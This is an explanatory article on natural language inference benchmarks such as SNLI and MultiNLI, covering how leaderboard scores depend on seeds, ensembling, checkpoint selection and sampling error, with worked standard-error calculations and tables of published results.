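# Model selection, ensembling and out-of-domain scores on natural language inference leaderboards

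## The task, the test sets and the steps behind a score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling how one sentence, the premise, relates to a second, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if someone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis, contradiction if they should reject it, and neutral otherwise. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and may be running for another reason. Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment.

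A system that labels such pairs well has to handle negation, quantifiers, tense and a good deal of everyday knowledge. Its output is one of three labels, so it is easy to score by accuracy, the share of pairs it labels correctly. Researchers rank NLI systems by accuracy on shared test sets in public tables called leaderboards, where neighbouring entries often differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. A gap of that size can come from a better model, or from a team trying more settings, training more copies of the same model, or letting several copies vote.

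### SNLI and MultiNLI

The dog sentences come from the instructions that about 2,500 crowdworkers received for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. A development set is labelled data that a team keeps out of training and uses to choose among models, while the test set is for the final score.

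Captions resolved an ambiguity in the labels. In an example that Bowman and colleagues discuss, one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Because captions describe photographs, writers could assume that both sentences were about the same scene. But captions also limited the language mostly to short descriptions of visible things, with little about time, belief or possibility.

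Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method with a wider range of sources. Their corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI in many papers), takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Five genres supply all 392,702 training pairs: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five, which have no training data, are the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short pieces on language from the periodical Verbatim.

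Every genre has 2,000 development and 2,000 test examples, which form two pairs of evaluation sets. The matched sets cover the five genres with training data and have 10,000 examples for development and 10,000 for testing. They are in-domain because their text comes from the same sources as the training data. The mismatched sets are the same size and cover the five genres without training data, so they are out-of-domain in genre. This shift is fairly gentle because the workers, the instructions and the way of writing hypotheses stayed much the same across all ten genres. The first competing systems in 2017 scored about equally well on the matched and mismatched sets.

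A challenge set is a harsher kind of out-of-domain test, with examples built to expose a particular weakness. The best-known one for NLI is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. In half of the pairs, a model that relies on shared words or word sequences will wrongly predict "entailment", as with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" predictions both count as non-entailment.

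The reference labels in SNLI and MultiNLI were decided by majority vote. For each development and test pair in MultiNLI, four more workers chose a label, and the majority among the five labels became the gold label, which counts as correct. In 1.8% of the validated pairs, no label got three votes. Standard evaluations leave these pairs out, so the matched development set has 9,815 usable pairs instead of 10,000. All five labels agreed on only 58.2% of pairs, and an individual label matched the gold label 88.7% of the time. The 88.7% figure slightly overstates the annotators' accuracy, because each annotator's label was part of the vote. Even so, a model at 90% agrees with the majority more often than the individual annotators did.

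### Hidden labels and GLUE

Anyone can download the MultiNLI test pairs, but not their labels. To get a test score, a team runs its model on the pairs and uploads the predictions to a website, which returns the accuracy. The first such site belonged to a competition at the RepEval 2017 workshop. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules. Teams could use the development sets to tune and select models but could not train on them. During the two-week evaluation period, each team could submit twice a day and see its accuracy on a random 25% of the test labels. The organisers then took the two systems from each competitor that scored best on that 25% and computed the final result on the other 75%. Afterwards they opened separate leaderboards on the competition site Kaggle, which score the full test sets and have no closing date.

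Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, made MultiNLI one of nine tasks in a benchmark of general language understanding. They obtained the private test labels from the corpus's creators, and their website scores the matched and mismatched sections. But it ranks systems by their average over all nine tasks, so a system's rank may depend little on its NLI accuracy. The site also limits users to two submissions a day to keep them from overfitting to the private data. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so a team with unlimited submissions could adjust its system to the test set without seeing any labels.

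### From training to a leaderboard entry

Most NLI systems since 2018 start from a pre-trained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned from large amounts of raw text by predicting missing words. The team adds a small classifier with three outputs and continues training on NLI pairs, a step called fine-tuning. The team then usually has five choices to make before its score appears on the leaderboard.

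1. Hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are the settings that training itself does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size and the number of passes through the data. The team trains with several combinations and keeps the one with the best development accuracy.

2. Checkpoint choice. A checkpoint is a model's weights as saved at one point in training. Accuracy on the development set goes up and down as training proceeds, and the team picks the moment to keep. For the GLUE baselines, Wang and colleagues checked development performance every 10,000 updates and stopped after five checks without improvement, unless the learning rate had already fallen below a set floor.

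3. Seeds. The random seed is the number that fixes the random initial weights and the order of the training examples, and a run is one complete training with one seed. In fine-tuning, most of the initial weights come from the pre-trained model, so the seed governs only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the data. The team decides how many runs to make and whether to report the best one or the average.

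4. Ensembling. An ensemble is several trained models whose predictions the team combines, most simply by majority vote. Here the choice is whether to vote at all, and over which models.

5. Submission. The team decides which system to upload, and sees a test score that may influence what it uploads next.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the random seed, and got models that scored nearly the same on MultiNLI but very differently on parts of HANS. Papers differ in how they report repeated runs. The GLUE baselines were the best of three runs, chosen by development score. *MaBERT* (2026), which introduces a new encoder, gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds for both MultiNLI sections. A best-of-three score will tend to be higher than a five-seed mean, even for identical models.

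The same tables also list both ensembles and single models. The Stanford NLP Group's page of published SNLI results, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, lists a 2017 network called DIIN at 88.0% alone and at 88.9% as an ensemble with about four times the parameters. A reader who misses the word "Ensemble" in the second entry would mistake it for a better design.

A modest search over eight hyperparameter settings, with three seeds per setting and three saved checkpoints per run, produces 72 candidates, and the team compares all of them on the same development pairs. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, so its development score tends to overstate its true accuracy. This matters more now that many papers report development accuracy as the result. McCoy, Min and Linzen did so because the test labels are private. They could fairly treat the 9,815 development pairs as a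 test set because they had not used them at any point in training, but a team that picked its checkpoint on those pairs cannot.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Even with no selection at all, a score on a finite test set is only an estimate. Suppose a model would label a proportion p of all pairs of a given kind correctly, and the test set is a random sample of n such pairs. Each pair is then like the toss of a coin that lands "correct" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

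SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its score on 10,000 randomly sampled items is √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples of this size would give a score within two standard errors of the true value, between 79.2% and 80.8%. At 90% accuracy, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

Scores on smaller sets are noisier because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The public leaderboard in the 2017 competition used 25% of the labels, or about 2,500 pairs per section. For a model at 75%, that gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than many of the differences teams were trying to measure. Scores on a single MultiNLI genre, which has 2,000 test pairs, are about as imprecise.

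The formula covers only the error from which items happened to be in the test set. It leaves out the variation between seeds and the effect of choosing the highest-scoring model. It also treats the items as independent, but several MultiNLI test items can share a premise, because workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise and no premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The real error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives. Comparing two models on the same items requires a different calculation, because the models tend to fail on the same pairs.

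### Where the test sets and scores stand now

The old leaderboards are mostly inactive. The top entry in the Stanford table, at 93.1%, dates from 2021. For MultiNLI, the top entry in NLP-progress' *Natural language inference*, a community-kept list of results, is RoBERTa's 2019 result of 90.8% matched and 90.2% mismatched.

Developers still compare new encoders on GLUE, which includes MultiNLI. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports an average of 91.0 across the GLUE tasks, and *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for a model of only 31 million parameters. NLI models are also used to check what large language models (LLMs) write. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a detector that splits a generated answer into small claims and uses a compact entailment model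 to test each one against the source text. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a similar method, with an encoder fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Machine-written claims paired with retrieved evidence are quite different from anything in MultiNLI's ten genres, so out-of-domain accuracy matters most for this use.

The other current use is testing LLMs, usually without NLI training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested several LLMs on the matched development set and on ANLI, a 2020 data set whose annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. They gave each model an instruction and a choice of three one-word answers. Some of their results are below, with standard errors calculated from the formula above.

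| System | MultiNLI matched development (%) | Items | Standard error (points) | ANLI, average of three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 9,815 | 0.3 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 9,815 | 0.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 9,815 | 0.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 400 | 2.2 | 77.9 |

The RoBERTa row combines scores from two models. The MultiNLI score comes from a base-size model, and the ANLI score comes from a larger one whose training data included ANLI. OLMo and Qwen score about the same on MultiNLI but differ by nearly 14 points on ANLI. Grok has the lowest MultiNLI score in the table and the highest ANLI score, though it was tested on few items.

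A fair share of the errors behind the missing 11 points on MultiNLI are probably disputes over the label rather than inferences that the best of these models cannot draw, because MultiNLI keeps any pair whose label got at least three votes out of five. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the LLMs on 168 new pairs in MultiNLI's style, which none of the models could have seen, and every model scored above 98%. These pairs were easier, and the researchers had kept only those on which every annotator's label agreed with the intended one. Correct answers are not always evidence of inference either. A simple word-counting classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 54.3% of the matched development set right, where guessing would give about a third.

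## What the first MultiNLI results showed

MultiNLI's creators published baseline test scores with the corpus, and outside teams' scores followed in the RepEval 2017 competition, which closed in June 2017. Later that year DIIN, a network with a different design, scored about four points higher than any single model in the competition. Ensembles outscored single copies of the same model both in the competition and for DIIN, and in the competition this changed who came first. The competing systems did about as well on the mismatched section as on the matched one, but DIIN scored a point lower on the mismatched section, which its creators attributed partly to how they had selected their model. Where scores appear as a pair below, such as 74.5/73.5, the matched score comes first.

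### The competition

Nangia and colleagues designed the competition to compare sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. A system had to encode the premise and the hypothesis separately before a classifier compared the two lists. This ruled out cross-sentence attention, in which a network compares individual words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, was ineligible because it relies on such comparisons.

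On the competition's website, Nangia and colleagues also told teams to label every pair independently. The three hypotheses for each premise had been written to have different labels, so a system that processed all three together could have used its label for one to narrow down the labels for the others.

Teams had about ten weeks to develop their systems before the two-week evaluation period. They could then submit twice a day, which let each team check up to 28 sets of predictions per section against the public quarter of the test labels. The final scores came from the hidden three quarters, so doing well by chance on the 2,500 or so public pairs did not raise a system's final score. The standard error of a score on the other 7,500 pairs was about 0.5 points.

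Five teams entered. Team alpha stacked three recurrent layers, which read a sentence word by word, and added gated attention, a new way of weighting the words (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, 2017). *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference* (Nie and Bansal, 2017) describes a similar stack without attention. The organisers' baseline was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The table gives accuracy on the hidden three quarters, and the gap is matched accuracy minus mismatched accuracy.

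| Entry | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha, ensemble of five runs | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Nie and Bansal, single model | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
| alpha, single model | 73.5 | 73.6 | −0.1 |
| Rivercorners, ensemble of four runs | 72.2 | 72.8 | −0.6 |
| Rivercorners, single model | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| LCT-MALTA | 70.7 | 70.8 | −0.1 |
| TALP-UPC | 67.9 | 68.2 | −0.3 |
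| BiLSTM baseline | 67.0 | 67.6 | −0.6 |

On matched data, alpha's single model scored one point below Nie and Bansal's. Chen and colleagues then trained it five times from different initial weights and averaged the five models, which cancels some of the mistakes specific to each run. Averaging added 1.4 points on matched data and 1.3 on mismatched data, and put alpha first on both. Nie and Bansal entered only a single model, so it is unclear which design would have won if both teams had averaged five runs. The gated attention named in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper contributed less than averaging. Without it, their single model scored 72.8 on matched data and 73.6 on mismatched data, so gated attention added 0.7 points on matched data and none on mismatched data.

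The Rivercorners team gained less from its ensemble. In *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*, Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2017) trained four copies of their network with different seeds and averaged their probabilities for each label. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on matched data (from 72.057% to 72.247%) and 0.8 points on mismatched data (from 72.055% to 72.827%).

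Part of the reason may be that the single model was strong. Balazs and colleagues had run eight versions of their network ten times each, and entered the run with the highest matched development accuracy of all 80. That run scored 72.3% on the matched development set, while the ten runs of its version averaged 71.3%. If the four runs in the ensemble were typical, they averaged about one percentage point below the single model.

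### A surprisingly small gap

Nangia and colleagues were surprised that no system did much worse on the mismatched section. The gap between matched and mismatched scores averaged almost exactly zero across the seven entries, and only Nie and Bansal's system did better on matched data.

The organisers took this as a sign that the systems had learned fairly general ways to represent meaning. Their follow-up analysis is less clear. They sampled 1,000 sentences from the matched test set and, for each one, found the sentence with the most similar encoding. Depending on the system, this nearest neighbour came from the same genre for between 55% and 74% of the sentences, compared with about 20% by chance. They concluded that the encodings still carry information about genre. But the test set contains three hypotheses for every premise, and the nearest neighbour was often one of these related sentences,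 which share a genre by construction.

The organisers also tagged 1,000 development pairs for features such as negation, antonyms and long sentences, and found no common feature on which the systems did dramatically better or worse than they did overall. That comparison is flawed because the figures for the TALP-UPC and Rivercorners systems are identical on all 13 tags in both sections, although the two systems were about four points apart overall. The TALP-UPC team published different figures for its own system in *Character-level Intra Attention Network for Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2017), so the organisers probably copied one column twice.

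A gap between the two sections is also a noisy measurement. The sections contain different pairs, so their sampling errors are independent and the variances add:

SE of gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. For Nie and Bansal's 74.5/73.5 on about 7,500 pairs per section, the standard error is 0.7 points, so their one-point gap is 1.4 standard errors. On the full test sets, with about 10,000 pairs per section, they scored 74.6/73.6, with a standard error of 0.6 points and a gap of 1.6 standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of data, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

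The BiLSTM baseline's gap changes sign between the hidden three quarters of the test sets, where it scored 67.0/67.6, and the full test sets, where Williams and colleagues report 67.5/67.1. Both pairs of scores appear to come from the same model. Williams and colleagues trained the model that scored 67.5/67.1 on MultiNLI plus part of SNLI, and the competition baseline also used SNLI. Their other BiLSTM, trained on MultiNLI alone, scored 66.9/66.9. Yang and colleagues also treat the two pairs as one model's scores, citing 67.5 in their text and 67.0/67.6 in their results.

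However, none of these papers confirms that the two scores come from the same predictions. If they do, the BiLSTM must have scored about 69.0% on the public quarter of the matched section, two points above its score on the remaining pairs, and 65.6% on the public quarter of the mismatched section, two points below. Each difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which is possible but a little unusual. A retrained copy of the model would explain the figures just as well. Either way, the gap went from −0.6 to +0.4 with no change in the model's design, and neither value is clearly different from zero.

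### DIIN

*Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) introduced DIIN, a network developed outside the competition and its rules. DIIN compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis, producing a grid with a list of numbers in each cell. It then processes the grid with a kind of convolutional network first developed for images. On the full test sets, a single model scored 78.8/77.8. A majority vote over an unspecified number of runs with different initial weights scored 80.0/78.7, a gain of 1.2 and 0.9 points.

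"Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space" reports that DIIN made more than 20% fewer errors than the strongest published system. That figure compares DIIN's ensemble, at 80.0% accuracy on matched data, with alpha's ensemble, at 74.9%. But alpha's system was a sentence encoder, built under rules that barred the word-by-word comparisons DIIN depends on.

The same paper by Chen and colleagues includes a fairer baseline for DIIN. They also trained their own version of ESIM, which makes such comparisons, and it scored 76.8/75.8 as a single model. DIIN's single model has a matched error rate of 21.2%, compared with 23.2% for that version of ESIM, a relative reduction of about 9%. Gong and colleagues' comparison lists ESIM only at 72.3/72.1, the score of Williams and colleagues' weaker version.

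ESIM's score depended a great deal on who trained it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports 74.1/73.1 for a third version trained on MultiNLI alone. The three versions differ by up to 4.5 points on matched data, slightly more than the gap between LCT-MALTA and the winning ensemble in the competition.

### Does matched-only selection explain the gap?

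Gong and colleagues noted that their mismatched test scores were lower than their matched ones, unlike those in the competition. They wrote that selecting parameters by the best matched development accuracy "partially contributes to this result". They also used matched development accuracy during training, switching to a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) when that accuracy had not improved for 30,000 updates.

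However, they report no experiment that tests the explanation, so the best available evidence is indirect. A direct test would take one set of runs and checkpoints, select the best checkpoint once by matched and once by mismatched development accuracy, and compare the test gaps of the two selections.

Selecting models on matched development accuracy alone can favour a model that suits the five training genres better than the other five, or one that was lucky on the matched development pairs. A better fit would raise matched accuracy on both the development and test sets, while luck would raise it only on the development set. If selection caused DIIN's gap between matched and mismatched accuracy, the gap should therefore be at least as wide on the development sets as on the test sets. DIIN's gap was 0.1 points on the development sets (79.2 matched, 79.1 mismatched) and 1.0 points on the test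 sets. The difference of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 0.8, so the results do not rule out selection as the cause, but they do not support it.

The other teams' results fit the explanation no better. The table below gives full-test scores where they are available. The single-model scores for alpha and Rivercorners come from the hidden three quarters of the competition's test set, and Rivercorners' mismatched development score is the average of its scores on the five genres.

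| System | Selected on | Development | Test | Test gap (points) | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivercorners, single model | matched | 72.3/72.3 | 72.1/72.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| alpha, single model | matched | not reported | 73.5/73.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| ESIM, trained by Chen and colleagues | matched | not reported | 76.8/75.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Nie and Bansal, single model | both | 74.2/74.7 | 74.6/73.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
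| DIIN, single model | matched | 79.2/79.1 | 78.8/77.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| DIIN, ensemble | matched | not reported | 80.0/78.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Balazs and colleagues chose one of 80 runs by matched accuracy alone, and their model still did equally well on both sections. Nie and Bansal selected on both development sets and had a one-point gap between the two sections. The most useful comparison is between the two models from Chen and colleagues, because the team, the training data and the selection rule were the same. Their sentence encoder had no gap, while their ESIM had a one-point gap. This suggests that the kind of model matters more than the selection rule, but the standard errors are large, so the evidence is weak.

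DIIN's gap is 1.7 standard errors for the single model and 2.3 for the ensemble. These gaps and the one-point gaps of ESIM and of Nie and Bansal's model are not independent evidence that accuracy falls on new genres, because all of these models were tested on the same pairs. If the mismatched test set happened to include a hundred or so unusually hard pairs, every model's score on it would fall by up to one percentage point.

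There is some sign of this. Nie and Bansal's model scored half a point higher on mismatched than on matched data in development but a point lower on the test, because its mismatched score fell by 1.1 points while its matched score rose by 0.4. DIIN's mismatched score fell by 1.3 points from development to test, and its matched score by only 0.4. The mismatched scores of two weaker systems fell much less, by 0.2 points for the Rivercorners model and 0.3 for LCT-MALTA's, according to Vu, Pham and colleagues (2017) in *LCT-MALTA's Submission to RepEval 2017 Shared Task*.

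Nangia and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both expected the gap to appear, or to widen, as models fit the training genres more closely. Gong and colleagues' development scores support this idea better than they support the selection explanation. Besides the main model, Gong and colleagues tested eight versions with a part removed or changed and ten versions of different widths. They say they selected on matched accuracy for the first group, and they probably did the same for the second.

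Across all 19 models the development gap averages only 0.1 points. The 11 models above 77% on matched data all did better on matched than on mismatched data, by 0.4 points on average. The other eight did worse on matched data, by 0.2 points on average. Every model answered the same development pairs, so chance in the choice of pairs cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. One of the eight is DIIN with its convolutional part removed, which makes it a sentence encoder. It scored 73.2/73.6, much like alpha's single model.

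The gap between matched and mismatched accuracy did not keep widening as accuracy rose, however. *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, the corpus website by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, lists a 2018 model as the best published result, with 82.1% matched and 81.4% mismatched, a gap of 0.7 points. In 2019, RoBERTa scored 90.8% and 90.2%, a gap of 0.6 points. Error rates had more than halved since DIIN, so the relative difference hardly changed. DIIN made about 5% more errors on mismatched than on matched data, and RoBERTa made about 7% more.

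### Are the two sections equally hard?

Equal scores on the matched and mismatched sections show that a model copes well with new genres only if the two sections are equally hard. One check is how often individual annotators agreed with the gold label. Williams and colleagues' per-genre figures average 88.4% for the five matched genres and 89.0% for the five mismatched ones. The mismatched labels are therefore slightly more consistent, so a model that scores the same on both sections could still be losing about half a point to the change of genre.

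Agreement is a poor guide to how hard a genre is for a model, though. Government documents have one of the lowest agreement rates, at 87.4%, yet they were ESIM's best genre, at 74.8%. The 9/11 report ties for the highest rate, at 90.1%, but ESIM scored 71.9% on it. Agreement reflects how clear the labels are to people, while a model may also struggle with long sentences or unfamiliar vocabulary that give people no trouble.

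Accuracy varies much more between genres than between the matched and mismatched sections. ESIM's overall gap between the sections was 0.2 points, but its accuracy ranged from 67.9% on Slate to 74.8% on government documents among the matched genres, and from 71.2% on face-to-face conversations to 74.7% on fundraising letters among the mismatched ones. If Slate had been a mismatched genre and the letters a matched one, with the same accuracy on each, the gap would have been about 2.8 points. Slate was hard even for models trained on it. Williams and colleagues trained simple models on one genre at a time and found Slate difficult for nearly all of them, while the model trained on telephone conversations did almost a point better on face-to-face conversations than on its own genre. The average gap therefore depends heavily on which five genres the corpus's creators kept out of training.

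The wording of the hypotheses suggests that the mismatched test set is slightly harder than the matched one, which differs from the conclusion based on annotator agreement. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypotheses, and it labelled 53.9% of the matched test pairs and 52.3% of the mismatched ones correctly. They called the pairs it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", then retrained DIIN and tested it on each group. DIIN got 87.6% of the easy matched pairs and 64.1% of the hard ones. The mismatched set has 1.6 percentage points fewer easy pairs, which would lower DIIN's score on it by about 0.4 points, given the 23.5-point difference between the groups.

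That is most of the 0.5-point gap in their retrained DIIN, which scored 77.0/76.5. On the hard pairs alone, it did slightly better on mismatched data, at 64.4%. But the hypothesis-only classifier had learned its word cues from the five training genres, so some mismatched pairs may count as hard only because their cues are different. The 2017 results are therefore not enough to show how much of the gap comes from a harder test set and how much from the genre shift.

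### Reproducing DIIN

Gururangan and colleagues' copy of DIIN scored 1.8 points below the published result on matched MultiNLI and 1.3 points below it on mismatched. They used the model without further tuning and trained it on MultiNLI alone, whereas Gong and colleagues had mixed in 15% of SNLI. On SNLI, their copy scored 86.5%, compared with 88.0% in the original paper.

In *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, a reproducibility report with the same title as the original paper, Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018) looked for the reasons behind such a shortfall. They did not know at first that the code was public, so they reimplemented DIIN from the paper's description. They tested only single models, and only on SNLI. With settings from their own random search, the network scored 84.48% on the test set. Accuracy fell to 82.21% when they instead used the missing details,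 which they had requested from Gong and colleagues.

The original code showed that the score fell short because Mirakyan and colleagues had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.5 and because their convolutional part differed from the original in several ways, some of which were unclear from the paper. With these corrected, the network reached 86.38%, still 1.6 points short. The code also had two dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training, that were not in the paper. Adding them made no difference.

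Mirakyan and colleagues also found that their model selection differed from that of the original code. They had been measuring development accuracy once per pass through the training data, or every 7,849 updates, while the original code measured it every 1,000 updates at first and then more often as accuracy rose. Measuring more often gives more checkpoints to choose from, and so a better chance of finding one with a high score. The original paper gave development accuracy as the criterion, but not how often the code computed it.

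Mirakyan and colleagues ran the original code and reached 88.28% on the development set, close to the 88.4% that Gong and colleagues report. They could not measure the model's test accuracy because the code had not saved its checkpoints. In their own experiments, development and test accuracy differed by at most about half a point, so the published test accuracy of 88.0% is plausible for the original code, though the written description was not enough to reproduce it.

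Their best version scored 87.27%. They trained it for 47 passes and measured development performance every 500 updates, which gave them about 740 checkpoints to choose from instead of 47. They had also switched to a sequence of three optimisers, so we can't tell how much of the 0.9-point improvement over 86.38% came from the more frequent checks.

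## Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints on a development set

Choosing the candidate that scores highest on a development set tends to find a better model, but that score overstates the model's accuracy. On MultiNLI, with nearly 10,000 development pairs, the best of 10 BERT runs that differ only in their seed scores about 0.4 percentage points above the average run, and at least part of that lead is luck. On RTE, an entailment task in GLUE with only 277 development pairs, luck can add several points. A team that trains more models than its rivals tends to get a more accurate one, even if its design is no better.

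### The search

The team first sets a search space, which lists the hyperparameters to vary and the range of each. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) describe a typical one for fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, on MultiNLI. They varied five hyperparameters: the learning rate (from 0.000001 to 0.001), the batch size (16 to 64), the number of passes through the training data (one to four), the dropout rate (0 to 0.3), and the warm-up, the part of the first pass during which the learning rate climbs to its full value (0 to 60%). They sampled the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.00001 and 0.0001 was as likely as one between 0.0001 and 0.001.

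Random search draws each hyperparameter setting independently from the search space. Grid search tries every combination of a few fixed values, and adaptive methods use earlier results to pick the next setting. Many researchers adjust the settings by hand. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) calls manual search the least reproducible method, because different people make different decisions.

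The team then trains a model with each setting and measures its development accuracy at intervals. DIIN's code, for example, did this at least every 1,000 updates. The team keeps the best checkpoint from each run, then picks the best of those. To study the search itself, Lourie and colleagues trained each of two models with 1,024 settings. Runs of one model, DeBERTaV3, took just over four hours on average, so its search used about 4,200 GPU hours, far more than most projects have available.

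### The expected best of k equally good candidates

Suppose a team trains k models that are all equally accurate, so that any differences between their development scores are luck. Let each score have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let any two scores have correlation ρ. The correlation is positive because the models all answer the same pairs, and an unusually easy development set raises every score. The score of model i is then

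Xᵢ = μ + σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z₀ is the luck that all the models share, so it has no effect on which one wins. The highest score is

max Xᵢ = μ + σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) · max Zᵢ

Z₀ is zero on average, which leaves

E[max Xᵢ] = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) · c_k

where c_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normals. Its value is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. It grows slowly, so going from 10 candidates to 100 adds less than going from one to 10.

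BERT runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points on the matched development set. This figure measures the runs' spread around their own average on one set of pairs, so it excludes the chance error they share and replaces all of σ√(1 − ρ) in the formula. The best of 10 runs should score 0.24 × 1.54 = 0.37 points above the mean, and the best of 100 should score 0.24 × 2.51 = 0.60 points above it.

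Checkpoints from the same run are more alike than separate runs, so picking the best of them raises the score less. If ten checkpoints had the same spread of 0.24 points but a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the best would on average score only 0.24 × √0.25 × 1.54 = 0.18 points above the mean. The 72 candidates in the earlier example came from 24 runs, so the best one's expected lead is smaller than it would be with 72 separate runs.

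### How much of the lead is real

Real candidates are not all equally good. Suppose their true accuracies have variance τ², and luck on the development pairs adds variance ν². The team sees only the combined variance, τ² + ν². If both parts are normal, the expected true accuracy of a model that scores x is

μ + (x − μ) · τ²/(τ² + ν²)

So a share τ²/(τ² + ν²) of the winner's lead is real. The rest is selection bias, the expected excess of the chosen model's score over its true accuracy. The table applies this formula to the BERT runs, assuming purely for illustration that half of the variance is real.

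| Runs tried | c_k | Expected lead over the average run, development set (points) | Expected lead on new data if half the variance is real (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Early in a hyperparameter search, much more of the difference between development scores reflects a real difference between models. A learning rate 100 times too high can ruin a model, and chance on 9,815 development pairs will not hide that. Once the search has found several good settings, the true differences between them are small, so chance has more influence on which one scores highest.

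Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, developed a way to separate the effects of the hyperparameters and the random seed. They assume that, near the best hyperparameters, a model's average score across seeds is a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, and that the seed adds normal noise. This implies a particular distribution for the best scores in a random search. They fit this distribution to the observed scores to estimate the average score of the best possible hyperparameters.

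In the MultiNLI searches, the distribution fitted the best 57% of the DeBERTaV3 runs well, and the best 54% of the runs with its predecessor, DeBERTa. The searches varied five hyperparameters, but the fit suggested that only one was effective, meaning that accuracy near the best settings depends mainly on one hyperparameter or one combination of them.

However, Lourie and colleagues checked their assumption about the noise only on ResNet18, an image classifier. They retrained it 128 times with each of eight settings, from poor to excellent. The scores were close to normal for all but the worst setting, and their standard deviation was roughly constant for all but the two worst. For MultiNLI, the good fit is only indirect evidence for the assumption. The method also averages over seeds but not over development sets, so a setting's score can still depend on luck with the particular pairs used.

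### What a fresh test set corrects

If the team scores its chosen model once on new pairs, the expected score is the model's true accuracy, because luck on the development pairs does not carry over. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrate this with classifiers that label an item from its K nearest neighbours. The error on the development set is an unbiased estimate of the true error for any single value of K, but it is biased for the value chosen because its error was lowest.

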